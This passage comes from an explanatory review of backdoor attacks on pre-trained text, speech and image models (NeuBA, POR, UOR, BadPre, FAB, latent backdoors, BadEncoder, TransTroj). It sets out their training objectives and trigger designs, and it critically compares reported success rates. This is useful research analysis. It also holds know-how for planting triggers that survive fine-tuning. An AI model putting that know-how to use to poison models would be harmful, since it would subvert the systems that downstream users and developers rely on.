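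The example also suggests why changing only the random seed can change the label, as Zhang and colleagues observed with NeuBA. If f stays fixed, each step of plain gradient descent adds to w a combination of the representations of the user's own texts, so any part of w at right angles to all of them keeps its random starting value. An artificial vector such as (1, 1, …, 1) may lie largely in directions that the representations of ordinary texts rarely take, and then w · v depends mostly on those random starting values. This explanation is only partial, because most users of language models retrain f too.

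### NeuBA and POR in their authors' own tests

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on both text and image classification. Most runs gave an ASR close to 100%, though the published figures are the best of five seeds for each label. They also examined how the backdoor was affected by trigger rarity, the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values inside a network). The user normally chooses the learning rate, so an attacker cannot rely on a favourable one.

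Shen, Ji and colleagues tested POR on twelve classification datasets, usually with 8,000 examples for fine-tuning. Their main measure is the smallest number of trigger insertions that flips a prediction, so lower numbers mean a stronger backdoor. The table gives averages over five triggers for POR and for RIPPLES, the task-specific attack, which they planted using SST-2. The datasets are ordered from the shortest texts to the longest.

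| Dataset used for fine-tuning | POR | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twitter (abusive messages) | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| OffensEval (offensive messages) | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Enron (email spam) | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Lingspam (email spam) | 6.17 | 8.85 |

RIPPLES needed six times as many insertions in Twitter messages as in SST-2 sentences, although the messages are not much longer. This is consistent with its poor results in the migration tests. POR worked well when the task changed but needed five or six insertions in emails. The number also varied widely between triggers. On Lingspam, one POR trigger needed 2.85 insertions on average and another needed 9.73.

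These counts have no clean-model baseline. Nine copies of a meaningless word might change some predictions in any classifier, so the high counts are hard to interpret. Counts close to one are better evidence, because one extra word rarely flips the prediction of an accurate model.

POR also worked on five other language models, where its two triggers needed between 1.00 and 3.13 insertions on Amazon reviews. Some classifiers use the average of all the vectors in a text instead of the classification token's vector, and an attacker cannot know which kind a user will build. Shen, Ji and colleagues poisoned one model to attack both kinds, and its triggers needed fewer than two insertions on average.

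### What the backdoor changes inside the model

To locate the backdoor, Shen, Ji and colleagues swapped parts between a clean and a poisoned BERT. A model with clean word embeddings and poisoned layers above them produced the same representations for triggered texts as the fully poisoned model (cosine similarity 1.00). A model with poisoned embeddings and clean layers behaved like a clean one. The backdoor is therefore in the layers above the embeddings, whereas the task-specific attack EP alters only the trigger word's embedding.

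They also looked at attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences the others. In an example sentence, the poisoned model's classification token attended strongly to part of the trigger from the seventh of twelve layers upwards, while the clean model's attended to the trigger very little. This pattern fits the exchange of parts, though one example can't establish how the backdoor works in general.

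### Whether more training removes it

Shen, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one poisoned model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers stayed strong with small training sets but began to weaken at about 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the backdoor no longer worked. Repeated passes over the same data weakened the backdoor much less. The number of trigger insertions needed for the attack rose during the early passes, then levelled off for the rest of the 25 passes. They concluded that large amounts of new data would defeat any trigger, but that most users have fewer than 100,000 examples.

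Results from Du and colleagues cast doubt on this limit. They fine-tuned a model backdoored with POR-1 on Yelp's 585,000 training examples, and its triggers still averaged an ASR of 99.6%, against 10% in a clean model. The two teams used different triggers and measures, and either difference might explain the gap. Still, a user with half a million examples can't assume that training on them will remove the backdoor.

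Another experiment tested the common assumption that a trigger must be rare to survive fine-tuning. Shen, Ji and colleagues planted nine trigger words that occurred between 128 and 40,124 times in the 8,000 reviews they used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the most common word had to be inserted 1.72 times on average to set off the backdoor, and the rarest 3.46 times, the opposite of what they had expected. Ordinary use of the common word did not set off the backdoor, because the model reacted only when the word occurred often enough.

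In a similar test, opinion words lost much more of their effect as triggers. The most frequent positive and negative words needed 8.4 and 14.8 insertions, respectively. This is probably because a sentiment classifier has to adjust how it handles opinion words but can leave other words roughly as they were. Each test used only nine words, so this evidence is suggestive. If the pattern holds, a trigger's durability will depend on the task, which a task-agnostic attacker does not know in advance.

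### How many labels chance alone would reach

Even a strong, durable trigger can lead to a label the attacker does not want. Planting more triggers raises label coverage. A simple calculation, which appears in none of the three papers, gives a standard for judging how well the vectors were chosen.

Suppose that a task has K labels and that each of n triggers lands on one of them at random. A particular trigger misses a particular label with probability 1 − 1/K, and all n triggers miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The expected share of labels that at least one trigger reaches is therefore

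1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

With 15 triggers and 14 labels, this comes to about 67%, or 9.4 labels. The calculation assumes that all labels are equally likely, that triggers land independently, and that each trigger works reliably on the label it reaches. None of these assumptions holds exactly. For example, similar vectors tend to share a label, and the final layer may give one label a larger region than another. Well-chosen vectors should beat the benchmark, because the design aims to stop triggers from landing in the same place.

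Shen, Ji and colleagues measured coverage with nine triggers for POR-1 and eight for POR-2, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They counted a label as covered if at least one trigger mapped to it.

| Dataset | Labels | POR-1 | Chance with 9 triggers | POR-2 | Chance with 8 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
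| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |

POR-1 fell well short of chance on all three datasets, as one would expect if its similar vectors often shared a label. POR-2 did about as well as chance or slightly better. On YouTube, roughly doubling the number of triggers raised coverage to 58% for POR-1 and 82% for POR-2, compared with chance levels of 86% and 85%.

Shen, Ji and colleagues took POR-2's results as confirmation that labels occupy evenly distributed regions, which symmetrical vectors can reach. Random labels would have produced much the same coverage, so the results only weakly support that explanation, though they do show that POR-2 avoids POR-1's clustering.

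### How UOR spreads the vectors out

Du and colleagues argue that hand-picked vectors may cover only part of the space and may suit one model better than another. In UOR, the attacker specifies no vectors. Training arranges the triggered texts into separate groups, and the position where a trigger's group ends up determines its vector.

The method is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to give similar representations to items in the same group and different ones to items in different groups. Here the clean texts form one group, and the texts with each trigger form another, which makes n + 1 groups. For a text i and another text p from its own group, the penalty is

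−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ],

where z is a representation, a runs over all the texts being compared with i, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the penalty reacts to differences. The penalty falls when zᵢ and zₚ become more alike, because the numerator grows. It also falls when zᵢ becomes less like texts from other groups, because their terms in the denominator shrink. Averaged over many texts, it pulls each trigger's texts together and pushes the groups apart.

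UOR's objective adds the same protection for clean texts as POR. This protection partly conflicts with the contrastive part of the objective, which treats all clean texts as one group and would draw their representations together. A model that gave every clean text nearly the same representation would be useless to its user, so the protective part keeps each text close to its original representation. With ordinary fine-tuning, clean accuracy stayed within about two points of a clean model's, even with 15 triggers. With prompt-tuning, in which the user trains a short learned prompt for the model, it sometimes fell much further, as on Yelp, where it was 49.7%, against 56.5% for a clean model.

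Du and colleagues also tested a version that optimises the triggers before planting the backdoor. The table compares both versions with POR on BERT by label coverage, counting only labels that a trigger reaches with an ASR of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Labels | Triggers | Chance | POR-1 | POR-2 | UOR | UOR, searched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
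| SST-5 | 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On DBpedia, an encyclopedia dataset with 14 labels, POR covered three labels, UOR seven, and UOR with searched triggers nine. UOR clearly improved on POR, but even its better version did about as well as triggers that always worked and landed on labels at random. Such triggers would cover 9.4 labels on average, typically varying by about 1.2.

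The comparison with chance is somewhat unfair to the attacks, because real triggers often miss the 90% threshold. On DBpedia, the average ASR over triggers was 54% for POR-1, 66% for POR-2, 81% for UOR and 90% with searched triggers. If only 10 of the 15 triggers were reliable, the coverage expected by chance would be 52% instead of 67%. Low coverage can therefore occur because triggers share labels, because they are weak, or both.

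The two problems appear separately in other rows. On Yelp, POR-1's six triggers averaged 99.6% but reached only one of the five labels. If each had hit a label at random, the chance of all six sharing one would have been 1 in 3,125, so their vectors must have been too similar for this task. On Yahoo Answers, POR-2's triggers averaged only 37%, and none reached the threshold. Better-spaced vectors would not have been enough, because the link between trigger and label was unreliable.

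All the DBpedia figures are multiples of 1/14, which would be an odd coincidence if coverage had been averaged over five runs, as the paper's other results were. The figures may come from applying the threshold once, after averaging, in which case they give little indication of how much coverage would vary between users.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Du and colleagues summarise their results with the label-averaged ASR, which is low when many triggers share a label. Across eleven datasets on BERT, UOR with searched triggers scored 84%, plain UOR 69%, POR-2 48%, POR-1 35%, NeuBA 23% and a clean model 4%. The two UOR and two POR versions ranked in the same order on BART and XLNet.

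On individual datasets, searched triggers sometimes did worse than plain UOR. On DBpedia with XLNet, they covered two of the 14 labels, while plain UOR and POR-2 each covered six. With BART, plain UOR covered eleven labels and the searched version ten. The way a user adapts the model also mattered. With prompt-tuning, searched triggers covered eight DBpedia labels and plain UOR covered nine.

Du and colleagues attribute this to each way of tuning reshaping the representation space differently. The attacker can spread the vectors evenly in the published model, but the final layer divides the space as it is after tuning, which the attacker cannot see. This limits any method that optimises vectors in advance, however well it does so.

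### Multiple choice and named entities

Outside ordinary classification, these attacks can disrupt a model more easily than control it. Du and colleagues tested six triggers on SWAG, a dataset in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations.

| Aim on Swag | Clean model | UOR | UOR, searched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 37.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| An answer the attacker specifies | 6.7% | 23.8% | 33.9% |

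The triggers made the model fail in two cases out of three, but produced the specified answer in only one out of three. This may be partly because such models usually score each continuation separately and pick the one with the highest score. If a trigger in the shared opening gives all four combinations of opening and continuation the same vector, they get the same score, and the attacker cannot steer the model towards any one of them.

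In named-entity recognition, a model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as not part of a name. Shen, Ji and colleagues poisoned the vectors of all the words in triggered texts. After fine-tuning on the CoNLL 2003 dataset, the model labelled 98.5% of the words in names correctly, but with either of two triggers present it labelled almost none correctly. It labelled most names as ordinary words, so a trigger could hide the names in a text.

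On the same dataset, Du and colleagues tried the harder task of making the model label the trigger word itself as a particular kind of name. With searched triggers, the ASR averaged over triggers was 91%, but a clean model already scored 65%. Averaged over labels, the ASR was only 33%, against 18% for a clean model. Six triggers reached three of the nine classes, fewer than the four to five expected by chance.

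### The disagreement over NeuBA

Other teams' tests of NeuBA have not matched the near-perfect results that Zhang and colleagues reported. Zhang's team also seems to have become more cautious. In the preprint's abstract, they claimed that NeuBA "absolutely controls" predictions on triggered inputs, but in the 2023 journal version they wrote that it "can well control" them.

Shen, Ji and colleagues tested three NeuBA models, two they had trained themselves and one the NeuBA team had published. The average ASR over six triggers was 31% and 36% for their own models and 31% for the published one. POR averaged 78% with the same triggers.

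Results varied widely between triggers, which the averages hide. In the published model, one trigger reached 98.7%, while the other five scored between 6.5% and 29.8%. Reporting only the best trigger for each label would suggest that the attacker has almost complete control over the model, at least for one label, while averaging over triggers would suggest that the attack mostly fails. The choice of score could therefore explain much of the gap between the original results and this test.

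UOR (Du and colleagues) and SynGhost (Cheng, Du and colleagues) also tested NeuBA. Both averaged the ASR over triggers, but their results differ greatly, as the UOR and SynGhost columns below show.

| Dataset | Clean model, UOR paper | NeuBA, UOR paper | NeuBA, SynGhost paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.6% | 11.9% | 46.5% |
| IMDB | 6.5% | 30.6% | 56.4% |
| Twitter | 7.9% | 17.3% | 46.9% |
| Enron | 1.8% | 1.8% | 29.7% |
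| Lingspam | 1.0% | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| Yelp | 10.0% | 37.3% | 48.3% |
| SST-5 | 35.8% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| AGNews | 4.4% | 38.7% | 8.3% |

NeuBA probably did better in the SynGhost test because Cheng, Du and colleagues retrained only the middle and upper layers of the model, which left the attacker's weights in the lower layers untouched. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way. NeuBA scored higher in the SynGhost test on six of the eight datasets, which fits this explanation.

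The amount of training data can explain very little of the difference in scores. The UOR test used about 60,600 training examples from SST-2 and the SynGhost test about 6,900, and less training should leave more of the backdoor in place. But both Lingspam training sets had about 2,600 emails, and the scores were still 4.5% and 49.1%.

Neither difference explains why NeuBA did much worse on AGNews in the SynGhost test. POR also fell on AGNews, from above 95% in the UOR test to 60% in the SynGhost test, so something about the SynGhost experiment seems to have weakened both attacks.

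The SST-2 results may conflict less than they appear to. Elsewhere in the SynGhost paper, Cheng, Du and colleagues measured an "ASR" of 42.2% for a clean model on SST-2. If that baseline applies here, NeuBA raised the rate by only about four points, close to the two-point increase in the UOR test. But the baseline comes from a different experiment, which may not have used NeuBA's triggers. A high baseline also cannot explain the disagreement on Lingspam, where the clean model in that experiment scored 4.2% and NeuBA scored 49.1%.

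Even in the SynGhost test, NeuBA averaged at least 80% on only three of seventeen tasks, while POR did so on eleven. Shen, Ji and colleagues also tested the model that the NeuBA team had published, so they did not have to reproduce the attack, and five of the model's six triggers still failed on most inputs. This result is the best evidence against the suspicion that the teams that retested NeuBA set it up badly. One could suspect this because all three teams were presenting rival attacks, and two of them share members.

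## BadPre and FAB, whose triggers only degrade the model

NeuBA, POR and UOR all try to make a trigger produce a specific label, so they spread vectors over a space that the user's final layer will later divide. BadPre, which attacks a text model, and FAB, which attacks speech models, try only to make the model fail. For that, they need only give triggered inputs a representation from which no final layer can recover the right answer.

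### Corrupting the guessing of hidden words

BERT learned language largely through masked-word prediction, guessing hidden words in a text from the rest. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues continue this training on a mix of clean sentences and sentences containing a trigger. The correct answer is still the hidden word in clean sentences, but they replace it with a random word when the sentence has a trigger.

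The following argument for why this should work is not from the paper. Suppose the random answer w does not depend on the sentence x. The model's penalty is −log p(w | x), and its average is lowest when p(w | x) = q(w), where q(w) is how often w is drawn. The best prediction is then the same for every triggered sentence. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore everything in the sentence except the trigger, since keeping the information a downstream task needs does not lower the penalty.

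This explanation fits a variant that failed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with its antonym instead of a random word, the fine-tuned models did about as well on triggered inputs as clean models. They suggest this is because antonyms fit the same contexts. Another possible reason is that a model must infer the hidden word to predict its antonym, so it still has to use the rest of the sentence.

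### What happened on ten tasks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on eight tasks from the GLUE language benchmark, and on question answering and named-entity recognition. On clean inputs, most scores stayed within about a point of a clean model's. The largest drops were from 75.4 to 72.4 in question answering and from 65.7% to 60.7% in RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE drop is hard to interpret because a clean model's score on triggered RTE pairs also varied by five points depending on which sentence contained the trigger.

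The table shows some of the results with triggers. For tasks with two sentences, the trigger was in the first. The last column gives the score of a model that ignores its input. The SST-2 score in that column comes from *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021), which reports the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The other scores in the column follow from the number of labels or the definition of the score.

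| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | BadPre model, trigger | Ignoring the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (accuracy) | 91.7 | 92.2 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question (accuracy) | 91.2 | 90.1 | 50.5 | about 50 |
| MNLI, relation between two sentences, three labels (accuracy) | 84.1 | 83.9 | 33.0 | about 33 |
| CoLA, grammaticality (correlation) | 54.2 | 32.3 | 0 | 0 |
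| STS-B, similarity of two sentences (correlation) | 88.2 | 88.0 | 60.1 | 0 |

The trigger wiped out nearly everything the model had learned on the first three tasks, but the correlation of 60 on STS-B means that the representation still held a good deal of information about how similar the sentences were. The argument about random answers therefore describes what training encourages, but the model only partly achieves it.

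Random guessing gives a correlation of zero on CoLA, so the backdoored model's score of zero is not "worse than random guessing", as Chen and colleagues describe it. The trigger also lowered the clean model's score by 22 points, so the backdoor does not account for the whole fall. Inserting a meaningless word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so some of the clean model's changed answers were probably right.

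### Whether BadPre activates a label

Du and colleagues, who designed UOR, did not test BadPre. They argue that it differs from a backdoor attack because it disrupts a model's normal performance without activating particular labels. This argument about definitions is weak, because someone who can switch off a content filter with a secret word has a backdoor into it, whatever the filter then outputs.

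The objection is stronger as a point about control. BadPre gives the attacker no way to choose a target label, and since all its triggers were trained the same way, there is no reason to expect different triggers to produce different labels. But two results suggest that a trigger often produced one particular label. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, triggered accuracy was 31.62% whichever sentence contained the trigger, and the model identified none of the paraphrases. On RTE, it was 47.29% in both cases. We would expect identical accuracies if the model gave every triggered pair the same label. An attacker could then discover that label by querying the finished classifier, as with POR, but probably couldn't get any other.

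For SST-2, accuracy alone can't show whether this happened, because answering "positive" every time and tossing a coin both score about 50%.

The same results weaken one of BadPre's claims about detectors. Chen and colleagues argue that trigger inversion, which searches for a small change with an abnormally uniform effect, works only against targeted backdoors. But a trigger that gives every input the same label has a uniform effect, so a user might find it by searching the fine-tuned classifier. Chen and colleagues did not test this. The abstract of the *BadPre* conference paper claims robustness against detectors more generally and mentions an adversarially generated trigger. The preprint's experiments used only one detector, a word filter, which stopped the attack in one test and mostly failed in another.

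### FAB and the fixed vector

Yun, Ronen and Sharif designed FAB for speech models in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*. Their trigger is an everyday sound, such as a siren, mixed into a recording at a random moment. The attacker trains the model f to minimise

κ · D(f(x + δ), v) + L(f, x),

where x is a recording, δ the trigger sound, v a fixed vector and D a distance. L is the penalty on an approximation of the model's original pre-training task, which keeps it useful on clean recordings, and κ sets the balance.

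The first part resembles POR with a single trigger, but v has a different purpose. It is the same for every recording, so it carries no information about what was said, who said it or how, and its position should hardly matter. With random vectors in place of the usual v, the trigger still made a speech recogniser get between 92% and 97% of words wrong, compared with 98% for the usual v. In UOR, by contrast, the positions of the vectors determine which labels the attacker can reach.

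Many speech classifiers use a weighted mix of all the model's layers. Corrupting only the last layer broke speech recognition, but a speaker-identification system still identified the right speaker 74% of the time, presumably because the earlier layers still held information about the voice. Corrupting an inner layer also spoiled the layers above it, and identification accuracy fell to 0.7%.

### Nine speech tasks

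The researchers tested FAB on speech recognition and on eight tasks from SUPERB, a benchmark for pre-trained speech models. The table gives the results for HuBERT with a siren as the trigger. Results for WavLM, the other model they tested, were similar.

| Task | Clean model | Clean model, siren | FAB model | FAB model, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (% of words wrong) | 11.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 98.4 |
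| Phoneme recognition (% wrong) | 5.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 99.8 |
| Keyword spotting (% right) | 95.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 28.0 |
| Intent classification (% right) | 98.1 | 95.5 | 98.2 | 6.6 |
| Speaker identification (% right) | 81.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |
| Emotion recognition (% right) | 62.0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Speaker verification (equal error rate, %) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 31.3 |
| Who speaks when (error, %) | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 25.3 |
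| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The siren had little effect on the clean model, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the damage. Speech and phoneme recognition reportedly fell to roughly random guessing. Speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, degraded less. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and guessing would give 50%.

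Most clean scores barely changed, but the speaker identification score fell five points with the siren backdoor and almost twelve with another sound, which a user who needed that task might notice.

The attack's results on these nine tasks are good evidence that it works widely, but they show less about whether it survives fine-tuning. According to the paper, users seldom retrain the whole speech model for anything but speech recognition, so on the other tasks the attacker's weights probably stayed unchanged. When the researchers trained a speech recogniser for about thirteen times as long, on at least 80 hours of labelled recordings, errors on triggered recordings fell below 20%. BadPre provides better evidence about survival, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models in the ordinary way for language tasks.

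The researchers also adapted POR to speech. When POR's trigger was present, the recogniser got 59% of words wrong, and its error rate on clean recordings rose from 11.4% to 14.2%. They searched for good settings for POR, but they were still comparing their own method with one designed for text.

### Playing the trigger in a room

An attacker standing near a microphone can't edit the digital recording. To test that situation, the researchers played 204 recordings through a tablet's loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone one metre away. In one version, the recordings already contained the siren. In another, a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone played the siren at the same time as the speech. The table gives the percentage of words that each speech recogniser got wrong.

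| Condition | Clean model | FAB model |
|---|---|---|
| Digital file, no siren | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Played aloud, no siren | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Digital file with siren | 13.8 | 99.9 |
| Played aloud with siren, one loudspeaker | 25.1 | 80.7 |
| Played aloud with siren, two loudspeakers | 24.8 | 82.7 |

FAB's backdoor worked when the audio was played through loudspeakers, but less well than with digital files. The FAB model's error was 58 points above the clean model's with two loudspeakers and 86 points above it with digital files.

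The siren also disrupted the clean model more, adding about ten points to its error. Loudness may explain this, since the researchers made the siren about as loud as the speech in the room but much quieter in the digital files. A siren that loud would probably be noticeable, too. The test covered only speech recognition, with recorded speech at one fixed distance, so we can infer little from it about how FAB would affect, for example, a voice-controlled lock in a noisy street.

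An everyday sound can also trigger the backdoor by accident, and users would have reason to investigate if their system failed whenever an ambulance passed. A trigger made of two sounds in a fixed order reduced this risk. The system got 82% of words wrong when the sounds played in that order and 12.5% wrong when the order was reversed, which is close to its error rate without any trigger.

### What the attacker gains by giving up the choice

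The clearest gain is that the attack can reach more kinds of task. Transcription and translation have no short list of labels for a vector to map to, but they still fail when the representation carries no information about the input. More labels also help the attacker. With K equally common labels, a model that ignores its input is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two labels and 93% for fourteen. Attacks that aim at labels become harder as the number grows, because there are more labels to cover.

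BadPre aims for outputs that are always incorrect, but its models still got half of the triggered film reviews right. To be wrong every time, a model has to identify the right answer and avoid it, and an attacker who doesn't know the task can't train it to do that. An attacker who knows the task can, for example by using wrong labels. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks image models with data similar to the user's own, and its untargeted version relabels each triggered image with a class the attacker knows to be wrong.

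A backdoor may also be easier to plant if the attacker does not try to choose the model's output. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained language models on data that included a small share of poisoned documents, then trained them further as chatbots. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned, but one meant to make it comply with harmful requests did not survive even at 0.1%.

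This comparison is not entirely fair, because safety training directly counters compliance with harmful requests but does not target gibberish after an unknown trigger. A third backdoor, which made the model repeat its prompt, survived at 0.1%, even though its output is quite specific.

### Measuring a failure without a target

Attack success rate (ASR) requires a target output, which these attacks don't have. Some papers report it anyway, counting any error as a success. *ImpNet* (2022) marks such figures with an asterisk in a comparison table to distinguish them from the others.

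Here too, error rates need to be compared with a clean model's. A clean model got 34% of triggered RTE pairs wrong, and BadPre's model got 53% wrong. In the multiple-choice test by Du and colleagues, UOR's searched triggers raised the rate of wrong answers by 28 points over a clean model, and the rate of answers the attacker specified by 27 points. Without that comparison, disruption looked twice as easy as control.

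*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) measures untargeted attacks by accuracy on poisoned data, where a marked drop means success. This is better, but drops are hard to compare between tasks. Chen and colleagues report a relative drop of 44% on SST-2 and 61% on MNLI, but BadPre reduced the model to guessing on both. The drop is larger on MNLI because guessing is less accurate with MNLI's three labels than with SST-2's two.

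One remedy is to calculate how much of the clean model's advantage over guessing the backdoor removes:

(S_clean − S_backdoored) / (S_clean − S_guess),

with both models tested on triggered inputs. None of the papers uses this measure, but their figures are enough to calculate it. BadPre removed about 99% of the advantage on SST-2, all of it on MNLI and 32% on STS-B. FAB removed 78% in keyword spotting (with ten keywords), 73% in emotion recognition and 57% in speaker verification. On this measure BadPre was the more destructive on ordinary classification, though the tasks differ too much for a ranking.

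Random guessing has no obvious score on free text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) measures a gibberish backdoor by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. It uses attack success rate (ASR) for a backdoor that makes the model switch languages, since that is a definite output.

### Harms that need a chosen output

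An attacker can sabotage a model without choosing what it outputs. FAB's siren could ruin a meeting transcript or stop a device from recognising commands. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that a publisher might put a gibberish trigger in its web pages to stop language models from using its copyrighted text.

Fraud usually requires a particular wrong output. A spammer gains nothing if the trigger makes the filter label every message as spam, and an impostor needs a speaker-verification system to accept a false voice. FAB's equal error rate of 31% does not show whether a system at its normal setting would wrongly accept strangers or reject its owner. Producing a false but plausible translation is harder still, because the attacker has to control a whole sentence.

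Sabotage is also easier to notice. A person reading a transcript in which nearly every word is wrong will see at once that the system has failed, even without knowing why, whereas a single wrong label can pass for an ordinary mistake.

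## TransTroj, which makes triggered images resemble a target class

With BadPre and FAB, the attacker cannot choose the output, and NeuBA, POR and UOR produce the attacker's chosen label only if one of their triggers happens to map to it. In another group of attacks, developed for image models, the attacker picks a class that a later task will probably include, such as stop signs or a politician's face, and collects some pictures of it. They then train the model to represent any picture containing the trigger as if it showed that class. If a user's task includes the class, the trigger should produce its label.

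### The latent backdoor and its frozen layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, called their version a latent backdoor because it targets a class that the published model does not yet have a label for. For example, an attacker could tamper with a model that recognises celebrities. After a company adapts the model to recognise its staff, the trigger makes the model identify anyone as a certain employee.

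The attacker plants the backdoor in an inner layer. Let Fₖ(x) be the output of layer k for a picture x, and φ the typical output of that layer for pictures of the target class. While training the model on ordinary pictures, the attacker also minimises

D(Fₖ(x ⊕ t), φ),

where t is the trigger and D a distance. Suppose the user then freezes the first k layers and trains only the ones above. Those upper layers receive nearly the same numbers for a triggered picture as for a real picture of the target, so they can hardly learn to tell the two apart. The more reliably the finished model recognises the target, the more reliably it mislabels triggered pictures.

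Yao and colleagues tested four tasks in which the user retrained only the last one or two layers.

| Task | ASR, several target pictures | ASR, one target picture | Clean accuracy, clean model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 91.8% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

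The face model lost more than five points of accuracy, which a careful user might notice. The attack also worked when the attacker's pictures came from a different source than the user's. The ASR was 100% with phone photographs of American stop signs and 99.8% with a politician's pictures from the web. An attacker who is unsure which class will matter can target several, but the ASR fell to 60% with nine politicians in one model.

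These results depended on which layers stayed frozen. In a 16-layer face model with the backdoor in layer 14, the ASR dropped to 0% when the user retrained any earlier layer. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed retraining more layers as a defence, though this also lowered accuracy when the user had too little data.

### BadEncoder and its reference images

The latent backdoor requires labelled pictures of the target and of other classes from a similar task. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, replaced most of these with unlabelled pictures. Their attack alters an image encoder, the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a representation. The attacker needs at least one picture a of the target class, called the reference image, and trains the encoder f to maximise

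s(f(x ⊕ t), f(a)) + s(f(a), f₀(a)) + s(f(x), f₀(x)),

averaged over many ordinary pictures x. Here f₀ is the clean encoder and s the cosine similarity. The first part pulls triggered pictures towards the reference image. The second keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so that a classifier will still recognise it, and the third preserves the representations of ordinary pictures.

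The attack works only if the user's classifier labels the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks, one at a time, and got ASRs of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier had misclassified the second and third trucks, so it did not label triggered pictures that resembled them "truck" either. With all three as references, the ASR was 99.2%.

Across six combinations of encoder and task, the ASR ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. Clean models tested on the same triggered images scored between 1.7% and 46.1%. The 46.1% came from the house-number task, where the target class, the digit one, was also the most common label.

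In all these experiments, the user froze the encoder and trained only a classifier on its output. The high ASRs show that the attacker can place triggered images near a chosen class, but they are not evidence that this placement survives further training of the encoder.

### Two resemblances

In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed TransTroj to work against users who retrain the whole model. They argue that retraining easily removes the effect of older triggers, such as a white square in a corner, because nothing in the user's data looks like them. They therefore make triggered pictures resemble the target class, first in the clean model and then in the altered one.

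The attacker averages the clean model's representations of a few reference images to get a vector r. They then search for a trigger t that maximises the average of

s(f₀(x ⊕ t), r)

over many ordinary pictures, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. This is trigger optimisation. The result is a faint pattern over the whole picture that makes the clean model represent it somewhat like, say, a sunflower. Wang and colleagues call this resemblance pre-indistinguishability.

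Next the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and alters the model to maximise

s(f(x ⊕ t), r) + λ s(f(x), f₀(x)),

where λ sets the balance between the backdoor and normal behaviour. This second resemblance is post-indistinguishability. Apart from the choice of trigger, the step is close to BadEncoder.

The second resemblance is why the trigger should produce the intended label. The vector r lies among the representations of real sunflowers, so a user whose task includes sunflowers trains the final layer to give that region the sunflower label. With NeuBA's artificial vectors, the label depends partly on chance.

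The first resemblance is meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning undid every change the attacker had made to the weights, a white square would no longer work as a trigger, but TransTroj's pattern would still push pictures towards "sunflower", because it did so before the attack. Training on the user's own sunflower pictures should also help preserve the backdoor. To label them correctly, the model has to keep the features it uses to recognise sunflowers, and the trigger relies on some of the same features.

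RIPPLe's formula, which compares the gradients of the user's and the attacker's losses, supports this reasoning. If the model responds to real sunflowers and to the trigger through shared features, a step that improves its recognition of sunflowers will often strengthen the trigger too. Wang and colleagues did not measure these gradients. Fine-tuning changes how the model represents every picture, so it could also alter the first resemblance, although they claim that this resemblance is fixed because it does not depend on the backdoor.

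### Twenty epochs of full fine-tuning

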